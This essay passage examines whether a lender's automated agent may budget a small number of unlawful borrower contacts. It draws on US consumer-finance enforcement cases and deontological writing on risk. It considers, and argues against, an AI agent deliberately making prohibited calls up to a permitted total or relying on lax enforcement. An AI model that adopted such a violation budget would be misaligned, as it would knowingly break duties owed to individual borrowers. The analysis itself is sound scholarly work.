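Most of these laws limit the actual rate or total, rather than its expected value. If a telemarketer with 10,000 answered calls per period planned for an average of 300 abandoned ones, it would exceed the legal limit in almost half of its periods, assuming the calls are independent. To reduce that risk to 1 percent, it would have to aim for an average of about 263.

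The agent could do better by keeping count. As the National Consumers League told the FTC, dialing by hand doesn't produce abandoned calls, so the agent could switch to hand dialing whenever another abandoned call would take the running rate above 3 percent, allowing for calls already ringing. It would then stay within the limit in every period, as an almost-sure constraint requires. It can do this only if its state includes how many calls have been answered and abandoned so far.

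The mortgage fee limits also apply to actual totals, although they cover one loan instead of a fixed period. Data checks and disparate impact are partial exceptions because both concern an underlying tendency, which is closer to an expectation than to a count. Examiners use a sample to learn about records they haven't read. In a disparate-impact case, experts treat the approval figures as evidence about a policy, so they ask whether chance alone could explain the gap. But neither inquiry allows a lender to plan to commit an expected number of violations.

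### Which harms the law tolerates

In many of these examples the harm is small, repayable or unavoidable, though the law may also allow a rate or total for other kinds of harm. An abandoned call usually wastes a minute, a lender can refund an excess fee, and a large data file will almost always contain a few mistakes.

But that description is imprecise. The FTC called abandoned calls an unavoidable consequence of predictive dialers, but telemarketers can avoid them by not using the machines. The FTC allowed some abandoned calls because it valued the savings from the dialers. Permits allow some pollution even though it can do lasting harm that no payment reverses. The law can also forbid even a small, repayable harm, such as an extra dollar on the lender's own fee. A sales call at 7:55 a.m. does little harm, but the rule doesn't allow any percentage of such calls.

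A better explanation for the consumer examples is that the company can't identify the bad cases in advance, just as Tate & Kirlin couldn't tell which of its letters were unlawful. A company using a dialer can't predict which calls will be answered while every salesperson is busy, and a lender may not know what an outside firm will eventually charge.

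## Collections and lending cases where each borrower counts

Telemarketing rules allow a limited number of abandoned calls, but most duties to borrowers have no permitted number of breaches. A company that breaches one of these duties for a small share of borrowers can still argue that it treated nearly everyone else properly. Companies settled five of the seven cases below, and judges ruled on the other two.

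### An app that promised no overdrafts

Hello Digit ran a savings app whose algorithm analyzed each customer's checking account and automatically moved money into savings. The company guaranteed that the app would cause no overdrafts and promised to pay the bank's fee if one happened. The CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC* summarizes the agency's August 2022 order, which found that the app routinely caused overdrafts and that the company didn't always pay the fees.

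The company estimated that 1 to 2 percent of its users overdrew their accounts because of the service, according to Vixio's *Hello Digit, Goodbye Savings* (2022). It received complaints about overdrafts every day, and nearly 70,000 requests for reimbursement from 2017 on. Until at least mid-2020 it reimbursed each customer for at most two overdrafts, so the customers with the most overdrafts were only partly reimbursed. NAFCU's *Algorithmic Action* (2022) adds that the company refused to reimburse customers who had canceled their subscriptions because of an overdraft.

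The CFPB ordered Hello Digit to pay redress totaling at least $68,145 to everyone whose request it had denied, plus a $2.7 million penalty. Its low error rate didn't help, because the company's own estimate was evidence that it knew the guarantee was false.

However, the company's duty here was to tell customers the truth, and no law required its algorithm to be perfect. An app that honestly warned of a 1 percent risk might have been lawful. By guaranteeing no overdrafts, the company made each customer a promise that any error would break. A lender would make the same kind of promise if it told borrowers that its agent never calls before noon once they object.

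### Software errors at Wells Fargo

The largest case concerns ordinary loan-servicing systems. In *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022), the CFPB found that failures between 2011 and 2022 misapplied car-loan payments, added incorrect fees and led to wrongful repossessions. The bank took some cars from borrowers who had paid or had reached an agreement to keep them. It paid $1.3 billion to more than 11 million car-loan accounts. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the order contains no argument about error rates.

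The order also doesn't give the total number of loans, so no rate can be calculated from it. It groups borrowers by what happened to them, and the averages below are calculated from its figures. The first row shows the fees the bank wrongly charged, and the other rows show the compensation it agreed to pay.

| Error | Accounts | Amount | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fees after staff misrecorded or omitted a payment deferment | more than 688,000 | $26.5 million | about $39 |
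| Harm related to repossession | nearly 850,000 | more than $246 million | about $290 |
| Borrowers wrongly recorded as dead, so the bank never considered them for easier mortgage terms | about 190 | about $2.4 million | about $12,600 |
| A formula error that denied borrowers easier mortgage terms | about 3,200 | about $77.2 million | about $24,100 |

The formula error overstated attorneys' fees, which made some qualified borrowers look unqualified, and some of them lost their homes. The bank noticed the problem in late 2013, concluded that it had hurt nobody, but still tried to correct the calculation. In March 2018 it discovered that the correction hadn't worked. These 3,200 accounts are a small part of a mortgage business worth over $250 billion, so a lender watching only its overall error rate could easily have missed them.

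Under the order, each borrower whose car was wrongfully repossessed receives fixed sums of $1,500 for transportation and $2,500 for other expenses, plus compensation for items such as the car's lost value. Handling other loans correctly doesn't reduce what the bank owes that borrower.

Most of these findings rest on a legal ground that gives weaker support to the idea of a duty owed every time. The CFPB called the practices unfair, meaning they caused substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. That test applies to a practice as a whole, so it can allow rare errors in a useful system.

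When the bank's automated system flagged suspicious deposits for employees to review, the bank typically froze all of the customer's accounts. More than a million customers lost access to their money, on average for at least two weeks. The CFPB required at least $150 for each affected customer and told the bank to use a narrower restraint, such as a hold on the single deposit, whenever that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. It didn't forbid the bank to suspect innocent people. A bank can't know in advance which suspicious deposits are innocent, but it can limit what it does to the customer while it finds out.

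### "A very small percentage of transactions"

Encore Capital Group made the low-rate argument most openly. The CFPB describes Encore and its subsidiaries as the largest debt collector and debt buyer in the United States. They had been under a CFPB order since 2015, and in September 2020 the agency sued them for breaking it.

Several of the claims concerned time-barred debt, which is debt past the legal deadline for suing over it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sues Debt Collectors and Debt Buyers for Alleged Violations* (2020) lists more than 100 lawsuits over such debt and more than 425,000 letters about it that lacked required disclosures. The CFPB also alleged that Encore left out other required disclosures more than 750,000 times and filed hundreds of lawsuits without the original account documents.

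Encore Capital Group (2020) said in a statement the next day that "for a very small percentage of transactions our execution was not immediately perfect". It added that it had corrected the problems and compensated the affected accounts more than three years earlier.

The company may have been right about the percentage, but the figure depends on what it counts as a transaction. A hundred unlawful lawsuits are few compared with all the calls, letters and payments a large collector handles, but they are a larger share of its lawsuits. Among its lawsuits over time-barred debt, the violation rate is 100 percent, because the law forbids filing any.

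The number of violations also depends on whether one counts breaches or losses. insideARM reports that 845 recipients of the letters paid a total of $125,000. That is about one payer for every 500 letters. The other recipients lost no money this way, but Encore still owed each of them the disclosure.

Encore settled in October 2020. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Settles Lawsuit with Debt Collectors and Debt Buyers* lists the terms as $79,308.81 in redress, a $15 million penalty and five more years under parts of the 2015 consent order. The agency had alleged that each violation of that order was a separate violation of the Consumer Financial Protection Act. Encore Capital Group's *Encore Settles CFPB Suit, Ending 2015 Consent Order* (2020) puts the redress at about $9,000 for 14 people and again describes the problem as a very small number of instances. Encore maintained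 that it had obeyed the law. No judge ruled on its argument, but the size of the penalty suggests that the CFPB didn't consider the case trivial.

The CFPB also acted against Portfolio Recovery Associates, another large debt buyer, in 2015 for suing tens of thousands of people using false affidavits, according to American Banker's *CFPB orders Portfolio Recovery Associates to pay $24 million*. The resulting order barred the company from collecting debts without a reasonable basis (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Cracks Down on Portfolio Recovery Associates with $24 Million Judgment*, 2023). In March 2023 the CFPB accused it of breaking that order, and the parties settled.

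According to a release cited by American Banker, the people due a refund were less than 1 percent of Portfolio Recovery Associates' active accounts. The company still had to pay at least $12.18 million in redress and a $12 million penalty (CFPB, *Portfolio Recovery Associates, LLC*). The refunds didn't cover everyone the CFPB considered affected, since its complaint alleged that unlawful credit reporting had affected at least hundreds of thousands of consumers (CFPB, 2023).

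Redress and penalties work differently. The Wells Fargo redress figure in this table is the sum of the main amounts in the order.

| Company | Redress | Penalty | Penalty per dollar of redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encore | $79,309 | $15 million | about $189 |
| Hello Digit | at least $68,145 | $2.7 million | at most about $40 |
| Portfolio Recovery Associates | at least $12.18 million | $12 million | at most about $0.99 |
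| Wells Fargo | about $2 billion | $1.7 billion | about $0.85 |

Redress depends on what particular people lost. The penalty is a single sum for the whole case, and it doesn't rise in proportion to their losses. A lender couldn't work out from these cases what one more violation would cost. It couldn't treat redress as the price of a violation either, since Encore's redress was trivial for a company of its size.

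### False reasons for refusing a loan

Earnest, a private student lender that used AI models to screen applicants and set interest rates, settled with Massachusetts in July 2025. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an application to give the applicant specific reasons. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that Earnest sometimes gave inaccurate reasons.

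Employees who rejected an application by hand had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out factors the models used, such as the type of degree or the default rate among borrowers from the applicant's school. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model did not produce a specific reason, an employee had to supply one without being able to see why the application had failed.

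Earnest denied the allegations. The settlement doesn't include the number of wrong notices or the total Earnest sent, and it records no argument about a low error rate. The $2.5 million Earnest paid can't be used to put a dollar value on one false reason, because it covered all the claims together and the attorney general could choose whether any of it went to applicants.

The required changes are much closer to per-case compliance. Earnest must have methods for checking the accuracy of "each reason on every individual Adverse Action Notice", the letter that tells applicants they were refused. A system that gave accurate reasons 99 percent of the time would not meet this requirement unless Earnest could also check the remaining notices.

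Regulation B, which implements the Act, excuses inadvertent errors in these notices. The exception covers mechanical, electronic and clerical mistakes that happen despite reasonable procedures, and the lender must correct them as soon as possible. It does not cover an employee who knowingly picks a false reason because the menu lacks the true one.

The attorney general also alleged disparate impact, because the school default rate penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. This claim rests on a comparison of groups, but the attorney general alleged in the settlement that Earnest broke the law "each time" it used the variable. A group comparison can show that a practice is unlawful, and the state can count every use of that practice as a violation.

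### Automated letters about old tax debts

Bankruptcy can cancel, or discharge, a debt, and the court's order then forbids creditors from trying to collect it. Two cases about tax debts show how much depends on the facts of a single account.

Continental Service Group (ConServe) collected overdue taxes for the Internal Revenue Service. In 2018 and 2019 it sent Brian Starling two notices about his 2002 taxes. A bankruptcy judge found that the debt had been discharged and ordered ConServe to pay $500 for each notice, plus $2,644 in legal fees. The ruling would have been a rare example of a fixed amount owed for each automated letter.

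Judge Cathy Seibel of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York reversed the earlier ruling in *In re Starling* (2021) because Starling still owed the tax. He had filed his return about four years late, after the IRS had already calculated what he owed, so the bankruptcy didn't cancel the debt. ConServe's letters were therefore lawful.

Seibel also noted that a court may hold a creditor in contempt of a discharge order only if there was no objectively reasonable basis for thinking its conduct might be lawful. But under *Jerman*, a reasonable misreading of the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act is not a defense. A cost function would have to treat legal doubt differently under the two duties, even if the letters looked the same.

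Suzanne Williams-McAuliffe's case ended differently. A bankruptcy court discharged her tax debts for 2010 and 2011, among others, in September 2019. The IRS sent demand letters about these tax debts in February, March and August 2020, although her husband, a bankruptcy lawyer, had told it about the discharge. The agency argued that the letters were automated and that the pandemic had delayed its work.

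In *Williams-McAuliffe v. I.R.S.* (2022), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of West Virginia rejected this defense. The judge accepted that one automated notice might be inadvertent, but said the IRS should have acted after the couple contacted it several times. The court awarded her $498.21 for the interest and penalties that built up on a later tax bill while the mistake held up a payment plan. Special limits on damages against the IRS kept the amount low, and the judge wrote that a private creditor would have faced significant sanctions.

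The ruling depended on what the IRS knew about this debtor and what it did next. The opinion doesn't discuss how many other discharges the agency had processed correctly. The lender's agent would be in the same position if it called a borrower at nine after she had told it not to call before noon.

### Duties owed each time

Four duties in US collections and lending law recur in cases like these, and none has a permitted number of breaches.

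- A collector may not sue or threaten to sue over a debt that the person doesn't owe. Regulation F applies the same ban to time-barred debt. The CFPB first proposed to cover only collectors who knew or should have known that the deadline had passed, but it left that condition out of the final rule.
- A collector must stop contacting a borrower who asks it to in writing. It may still send a few kinds of message, such as notice that it intends to take a particular legal step.
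- A collector generally may not reveal a debt to third parties. The exceptions include the borrower's lawyer, the creditor and credit bureaus.
- A lender must give each applicant it turns down a statement of the specific reasons, or tell the applicant how to get one.

All four have exceptions, but these depend on facts about the borrower, the message or the recipient, never on how the company treated its other customers.

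The bona fide error defense can excuse some mistakes under the first three duties, and Regulation B's allowance for inadvertent errors applies to the fourth. In both cases the company has to explain the particular mistake, and it can't do that by pointing to a low total.

### How agencies choose their cases

Scale still matters a great deal in enforcement. The CFPB built its case against Encore on hundreds of thousands of letters and disclosures, and it would almost certainly not have sued over one. Its Wells Fargo order covers the roughly 190 borrowers whom the bank had recorded as dead, but the case involved millions of accounts. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires bank regulators to refer a lender to the Justice Department when they find a "pattern or practice" of discrimination in refusing or discouraging applications.

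A lender that makes ten prohibited calls a month might therefore never hear from a federal agency. If it set its budget at the number of violations regulators usually overlook, it could realistically allow ten a month. Its remaining risk would come from borrowers who sue, and the Supreme Court has made some of those suits harder to bring.

### The need for concrete harm

*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit bureau that compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion placed alerts on the files of law-abiding people who shared a name with someone on the list. The class had 8,185 members, and TransUnion sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months the case covered.

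The Court held by five votes to four that only those 1,853 could sue in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. The other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. Concrete harm needn't be financial, since the Court treated the harm from the reports TransUnion had sent out as similar to defamation.

The decision limits who can sue, but it doesn't make TransUnion's conduct toward the 6,332 lawful. The majority assumed that the company had broken its duty to everyone in the class to use reasonable procedures. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the company owed its duties to individual consumers, and that violating a person's legal right had historically been enough to let that person sue. He also pointed out that state courts, which don't have to follow the federal rule on standing, might hear the claims the Court had turned away.

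The ruling gives little support to averaging harm across a class, because every class member must show harm to recover damages. Serious harm to the 1,853 couldn't make up for the lack of harm to the others. But the ruling also removed three-quarters of the claims against the company from federal court.

The same problem has affected the ban on telling third parties about a debt. In *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection and Management Services* (2022), a man argued that a collector broke the ban by sending his details to an outside company that printed and mailed its letters. The full Eleventh Circuit held that he couldn't sue in federal court because the information had never become public. It didn't decide whether the disclosure was lawful.

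An agent that learned only from successful lawsuits would record no cost for Hunstein's letter or for the 6,332 alerts.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

The CFPB brought four of the cases above between 2020 and 2023, and its priorities have since changed. In April 2025 its chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, told staff to halve the number of examinations and to focus on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses. The memo kept debt collection among the priorities but ruled out lending discrimination cases based only on statistics.

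These priorities put individual harm ahead of group patterns, but they leave out breaches that cause no measurable loss. By that standard, the 845 people who paid Encore would matter more than the hundreds of thousands who received a defective letter and paid nothing.

The CFPB has not abandoned its earlier collection cases. Portfolio Recovery Associates asked a federal court to release it from its 2023 settlement, saying that online financial influencers and credit repair companies had caused it trouble. The CFPB opposed the request in April 2026, according to Law360's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Portfolio Recovery Associates, LLC*.

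The CFPB's new initiatives are in other areas. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* describes the agency's pledge to pursue banks that allegedly discriminate in denying people accounts. Law360 thinks this may conflict with the agency's commitment to avoid "novel legal theories". Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the agency will also stop publishing consumers' own descriptions of their complaints. Consumer advocates warn that this will make patterns of misconduct harder for the public to see.

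Congress may reduce the CFPB's role further. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Rewrite CFPB Supervision, Enforcement Rules* (2026) describes a Republican bill, introduced by September 2026, that would change the agency's funding and enforcement powers. The bill would also raise the threshold for CFPB supervision of banks from $10 billion in assets to $30 billion.

States can act where the CFPB doesn't. Massachusetts settled with Earnest three months after the memo, partly over the kind of statistical claim the CFPB had just given up. State attorneys general can also enforce the federal Consumer Financial Protection Act, and borrowers can still sue collectors. But a borrower in a state with an active attorney general is now better protected than one elsewhere, even though federal law gives both the same rights.

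### Whether discretion changes the duty

An agency that declines to bring a case hasn't necessarily decided that the conduct was lawful. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court explained that an agency must assess whether a violation occurred and, separately, whether pursuing it is the best use of the agency's resources.

When regulators use their discretion to conduct fewer examinations, they lower the probability p of catching a violator in Becker's formula, so the same fine deters less. A lender that treats the law as a price will respond by making more prohibited calls. But the cost function c is supposed to mark whether a call breaks the law, and calling a borrower who has validly objected breaks it regardless of how many examiners the CFPB employs.

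Holmes's bad man would reply that a duty nobody enforces means nothing in practice. This argument has some force when officials ignore a violation consistently and openly, as police do with drivers a few miles per hour over the limit. Many people would say the real speed limit is higher than the number on the sign. But a driver who relies on this leeway has no defense if an officer decides to write a ticket.

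The lender's position is even less secure, because one agency's restraint doesn't bind the states, the borrowers or the agency's next director. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Act, the CFPB generally has three years after it discovers a violation to sue, so a lender's log of deliberate calls made while enforcement was light could become evidence after enforcement tightens.

Regulators can change a duty. The FTC wrote the 3 percent allowance for abandoned calls into a public rule after asking for comments. The CFPB could propose a similar allowance for calls at inconvenient hours, but the allowance would have to fit the statute that forbids those calls. Until a regulator or Congress changes the duty, a lender that bases its budget on the usual level of enforcement is only predicting how many borrowers will go without a remedy.

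## Moral duties under risk

A regulator can make some violations lawful by writing a new rule, but nobody can change a moral duty that way. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether a duty can be a limit on how often people break it. They also disagree about what a duty requires of someone who can't be sure which acts would break it.

### Constraints and goals

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes two ways of giving weight to rights. One is to minimize rights violations, which Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights". The other is to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing violations. Suppose a mob will go on killing until the authorities punish a man they know to be innocent. The authorities should punish him if their goal is to minimize violations, but a side constraint against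 punishing the innocent rules this out. Nozick defends side constraints on the ground that people lead separate lives, so the man gets nothing in return when his punishment spares others.

Engineers call a violation budget a constraint because it limits the pursuit of reward. In Nozick's terms, however, it is closer to the goal of minimizing violations. It limits only the total, so the agent can exchange a violation against one borrower for a violation against another. The main difference is that a budget permits violations up to its limit, even when the agent could commit fewer. In the running example, the budget is more lenient than the goal, since an agent that minimized prohibited calls would make none.

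A budget also differs from Nozick's goal because it counts only the agent's own violations, while the goal counts everyone's. If the lender's agent could stop a rival collector from making fifty prohibited calls by making one itself, the formula would give it no reason to do so. Most people would agree with that result in more serious cases. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley, 2013) describes a person who could violate one victim's rights to prevent two other people from similarly violating the rights of two other victims. Intuitively, she may not do it. Deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even if they lead to better results, has to explain why not. A common explanation is that each of us is responsible for our own wrongs and has no duty to minimize wrongs in general.

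### Breaking a duty once to avoid breaking it later

That explanation doesn't cover every case. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, asks what a person should do if she can kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, gives a milder version, in which telling one lie is the only way a person can avoid telling five equally bad ones.

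Suppose the lender's agent has mistakenly queued five calls for 9 a.m. to borrowers who asked for no calls before noon. The cancel function has failed, and the only way to clear the queue is to immediately call a sixth borrower who made the same request. With a budget of one, the agent must call the sixth borrower, because its total would otherwise be five. With a budget of zero, no plan qualifies. A side constraint forbids the sixth call, even though that call would prevent the other five.

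Johnson rejects the view that people may break a duty whenever doing so minimizes their own breaches, and proposes a duty relative to both the agent and the time. This duty concerns whether the agent would be wronging someone now, not how many wrongs she will have committed by the end. Tarsney similarly ties the duty to each choice, and thinks that refusing to trade one breach for another is a central feature of deontology.

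In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) argues that moral rules apply to acts. "Do not kill" forbids killing rather than setting a number of killings to keep low. Tenenbaum thinks that if the point of a duty were to prevent a bad state of affairs, it would be hard to explain why it matters so much who brings that state about, or when.

A simpler explanation may be that the sixth borrower asked the lender not to call, and the lender's mistake with five other accounts didn't cancel her request. When the wrong is as small as an early call, many people would probably make the trade anyway and apologize to her, but far fewer would accept it if the wrong were a killing.

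### The two skiers

An absolute duty is one that no amount of good can override. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that theories with such duties can't deal with uncertainty. In their best-known example, two skiers head down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots the skier first. Under the marksman's moral theory, he must kill deliberate attackers to save others but must never kill someone who poses a threat by accident. He doesn't know whether either skier realizes what is about to happen.

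If the theory forbids any act with some risk of killing an innocent person, it forbids nearly everything. If it forbids only acts that are certain to kill one, it forbids almost nothing. The natural compromise is a threshold. Suppose the theory permits a shot when the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5 percent, and for each skier, independently, the chance is 4 percent. Each shot is then permissible. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is

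1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784,

or 7.84 percent, so the same threshold forbids shooting both. The marksman might even be able to hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act has a 7.84 percent risk and is therefore forbidden, although it has the same result as two permissible shots.

The threshold violates a principle that Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases in which one act changes the effect of the other. For example, cutting either of two wires might disarm a bomb, but cutting both might set it off. The two shots don't interact in this way.

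Risk also adds up across actions under chance constraints. Suppose an agent may take any action with less than a 5 percent risk of a violation. Seventeen independent actions at 4 percent each are slightly more likely than not to include at least one violation, and 10,000 will include about 400. If the 5 percent limit applies to all 10,000 actions together, each can carry a risk of only about five in a million. A developer can enforce a limit per action or a limit on all actions together, but can't use the same number for both.

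A budget on expected cost avoids the contradiction because it limits only the total, not each act. But it also makes the right way to treat one person depend on how the agent has treated others. In Huemer's example, each jury must keep its combined risk of punishing the innocent below a fixed level. One jury might need only 95 percent confidence in a defendant's guilt, while another might need 99 percent because it had already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence. Tarsney finds it similarly implausible that one person may take a risk and another may not, just because the second has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

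### A separate limit for each person

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) keeps the threshold but bases the duty on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to his own 4 percent risk. Nobody faces the combined risk of 7.84 percent, so nobody has a complaint strong enough to forbid the two shots together. *Moral absolutism defended* (Hawley, 2008) also defends a version of the threshold view against Jackson and Smith.

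A limit on the risk to each person helps explain why criminal courts are permissible. Over the years, any court system will almost certainly punish some innocent people. If a one-in-1,000 chance of innocence is low enough to convict a defendant, a million convictions will include about a thousand innocent people, but no defendant's risk will have exceeded the limit.

The contradiction returns when both risks fall on the same person. If two independent acts each have a 4 percent chance of violating someone's rights, that person faces a 7.84 percent risk of at least one violation. Huemer thinks such cases are less common than risks spread over different people. In debt collection they are routine, because a collector calls the same borrower repeatedly.

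A limit on each person's risk also permits too much when victims are chosen at random. Huemer imagines a soldier in a just war who must keep every innocent person's risk at or below 10 percent. He could end the war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he could have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians. The rule forbids shooting the brother but allows the missile strike, because each civilian's risk is 10 percent.

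In Tenenbaum's example, a driver's car contains a virus that will escape if he drives to a shop for running shoes. The virus will then spread around the world until it reaches and kills the only person who isn't immune at that moment. The trip would almost certainly kill someone, so he obviously shouldn't go, even though each person's risk is only about one in seven billion.

The reply by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch therefore solves the skier case, but it can't supply the only limit on risk. Seth Lazar's *Duty And Doubt* describes the reply as intentionally very limited in scope. A lender would need to limit both the total risk and the risk to each borrower. A limit on the total alone can leave ten particular borrowers with no protection, as the earlier comparison of policies showed, and a limit for each borrower alone allows any number of victims if the population is large enough.

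### Judging each choice or the whole series

Tarsney avoids the contradiction by judging every choice separately. On this view, a pair of shots has no moral status beyond that of each shot, so the pair is permissible if both shots are. Hitting both skiers with one bullet still counts as two choices, because the marksman could have spared either skier.

Tarsney also gives a reason for setting the threshold at 50 percent in the simplest cases. Suppose a person isn't sure whether she promised to help a friend paint a house, and she would rather go to a game. If the chance that she promised is at least 50 percent, helping gives her at least as good a chance as the game of reaching any given level of moral or personal value, and a better chance of reaching some. Choosing the game would then be irrational, however much she enjoys it. Tarsney accepts that 50 percent is far too lax for a judge who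 might punish an innocent person, but regards it as a minimum requirement that other arguments could make stricter.

Judging choices separately has a strange result if the marksman can't aim at one skier alone. He then faces a single choice with a 7.84 percent risk and isn't allowed to shoot, though he would be allowed to kill both skiers with separate shots. A software developer would face the same problem. If the developer can set the agent's behavior separately for each of 10,000 accounts, each of those choices might pass, but a single setting for all the accounts might fail, even though the borrowers' risks are the same.

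Tenenbaum instead accepts that permissible acts can add up to an impermissible series. Suppose an office worker brings a dog to work, although an unknown colleague has a severe allergy. The colleague is in danger only if all three get stuck in an elevator together, which is very unlikely on any one trip. Then the worker becomes the elevator operator and rides up and down with the dog all day. Each trip is as safe as before, but bringing the dog every day now puts the colleague in real danger. The worker should leave the dog at home as a general policy, though a rare exception would not be wrong.

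This suits an automated agent better than Tarsney's view does. A small collector who makes one call with a 4 percent chance of being prohibited takes one small risk. A lender that programs its agent to make every such call across 10,000 accounts adopts a policy that it expects to produce hundreds of violations. Like the elevator operator, the lender can't defend its policy by saying that each risk is small.

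But Tenenbaum doesn't think every combination of acts should count as one large act. Setting up a court system is a different kind of act from holding a trial, and a rule for trials doesn't automatically apply to the system. Tenenbaum gives no formula for deciding when a series needs its own judgment, so a developer would have to decide that.

### Multiplying a duty's weight by its probability

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute duties. Some theories give a duty lexical priority, meaning that it outweighs any quantity of lesser goods. If the duty instead has a large but finite weight W, a probability p of breaking it counts p × W against an act. A 4 percent risk counts for 0.04W and two such risks for 0.08W, so there is no threshold that the two risks could cross together but not separately. Huemer points out that W can be so high that only extreme circumstances outweigh the duty.

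This is the same calculation as charging an agent λ for each expected violation. It achieves consistency by letting enough revenue outweigh the duty. Someone who thinks no amount of revenue justifies a deliberate breach would have to give up that belief because of puzzles about doubtful cases.

Tenenbaum calls this approach the multiplicative model and argues that deontologists have no reason to adopt it. Multiplying by probability makes sense for someone who wants as much of something as possible, such as an investor comparing expected returns. But if lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, it isn't clear that a 10 percent chance of having lied expresses a tenth as much disrespect. Nor does probability alone determine how wrong an act is. Tenenbaum says he is a bad driver and a far worse shot, so a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than someone he shot at from ten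 meters away, yet only the shooting would count as endangering the other person.

Tenenbaum replaces the product with different rules for different kinds of act. Killing is forbidden, endangering someone's life requires a very important purpose, and imposing a trivial risk requires only a modest one. A lack of knowledge changes which acts are available. To comply with a duty to serve vegetarian guests a vegetarian meal, a host must ask the guests whether they eat meat, and estimating the odds is not enough. A lender that keeps poor records of when borrowers may be called is much like Tenenbaum's meat lover, who avoids calling the guests for fear of learning that they are vegetarians.

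This approach gives better guidance for the garbled voicemail than a 10 percent cost does. The agent shouldn't weigh one-tenth of a violation against the revenue, because it can find out what the borrower said. The approach helps less when nobody can resolve the doubt, since a program needs an exact boundary for "endangering" and the word doesn't have one.

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach tests several kinds of absolute duty against formal conditions. These require, among other things, that some risky acts be permissible, that others be impermissible, and that a set of acts get the same verdict whether one describes them singly or together. Lee-Stronach proves that no fixed threshold on the riskiness of an act can meet all the conditions. Limiting expected violations or their variance instead of probability doesn't help, because small permissible risks can add up to any fixed level.

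Two kinds of rule pass. A lexicographic rule ranks options by expected compliance first and uses benefits only to break ties, as the earlier ranking did with revenue. It works well for a lender that can always avoid prohibited calls, but when every option carries some risk, it lets the smallest difference in risk override any benefit. A bounded rule caps how much benefits can count. If a violation weighs 100 and benefits can never total more than 90, no benefit justifies a violation that is sure to happen, but a benefit of 10 can justify a 4 percent risk. A benefit of 90 could also justify an 89 percent risk. Lee-Stronach defends such caps by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong to achieve it.

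Jackson and Smith's argument therefore defeats a simple fixed threshold, but not every absolute duty. It also has little bearing on deliberate violations. If the agent's records show that a borrower asked for no calls before noon, a call at 9 a.m. is almost certain to break the duty and fails any reasonable threshold. It is harder to decide how to treat a policy whose victims nobody has identified yet.

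### Chances beforehand and victims afterward

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), judges an act by whether people could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. Each person objects on their own behalf, so many small complaints can't together outweigh one large one. The theory therefore suits duties owed to each borrower, but it leaves open whether a person's complaint depends on the risk she faced or on what happened to her.

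In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* view, on which whether an act is justifiable to each person depends on the risks that person faces beforehand. Suppose a deadly virus threatens a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a lasting disability. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of full protection but otherwise fail, so about a thousand children would die. Before anyone knows who would die, each child has good reason to prefer the second vaccine, and on Frick's view this makes it justifiable to each of them. If doctors knew in advance which thousand children the second vaccine would fail, those children would face certain death and could reasonably reject it.

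The opposing *ex post* view does not discount a person's complaint because the harm was unlikely. A thousand children will die under the second vaccine, and each death is worse than any disability under the first. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve support this approach in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2013). Someone who knew every outcome would know that particular children had very strong complaints. They argue that if a decision maker with full information would make the same choice however the chances turned out, a decision maker should make that choice even without knowing who will be harmed. Tarsney raises a related worry, that killing some people to save many shouldn't become permissible because the killer has carefully avoided learning who they are.

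But the *ex post* view is hard to reconcile with ordinary activities that carry some risk. Air travel will eventually kill someone on the ground, and no passenger's convenience matters as much as that person's life. If every complaint counted in full, flying would be hard to justify. The *ex ante* view explains why people may accept small risks from useful activities, as long as the risk to each person is reasonable.

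### Violations by lot and violations against chosen people

The two views largely agree when the agent makes all ten of its prohibited calls to known borrowers, for example because their accounts are the most profitable. A borrower who is certain to be called has a full complaint both before and after the call. The lender can't weaken her complaint by averaging her risk with that of the 9,990 people it leaves alone, because under both views other people's safety doesn't offset her risk.

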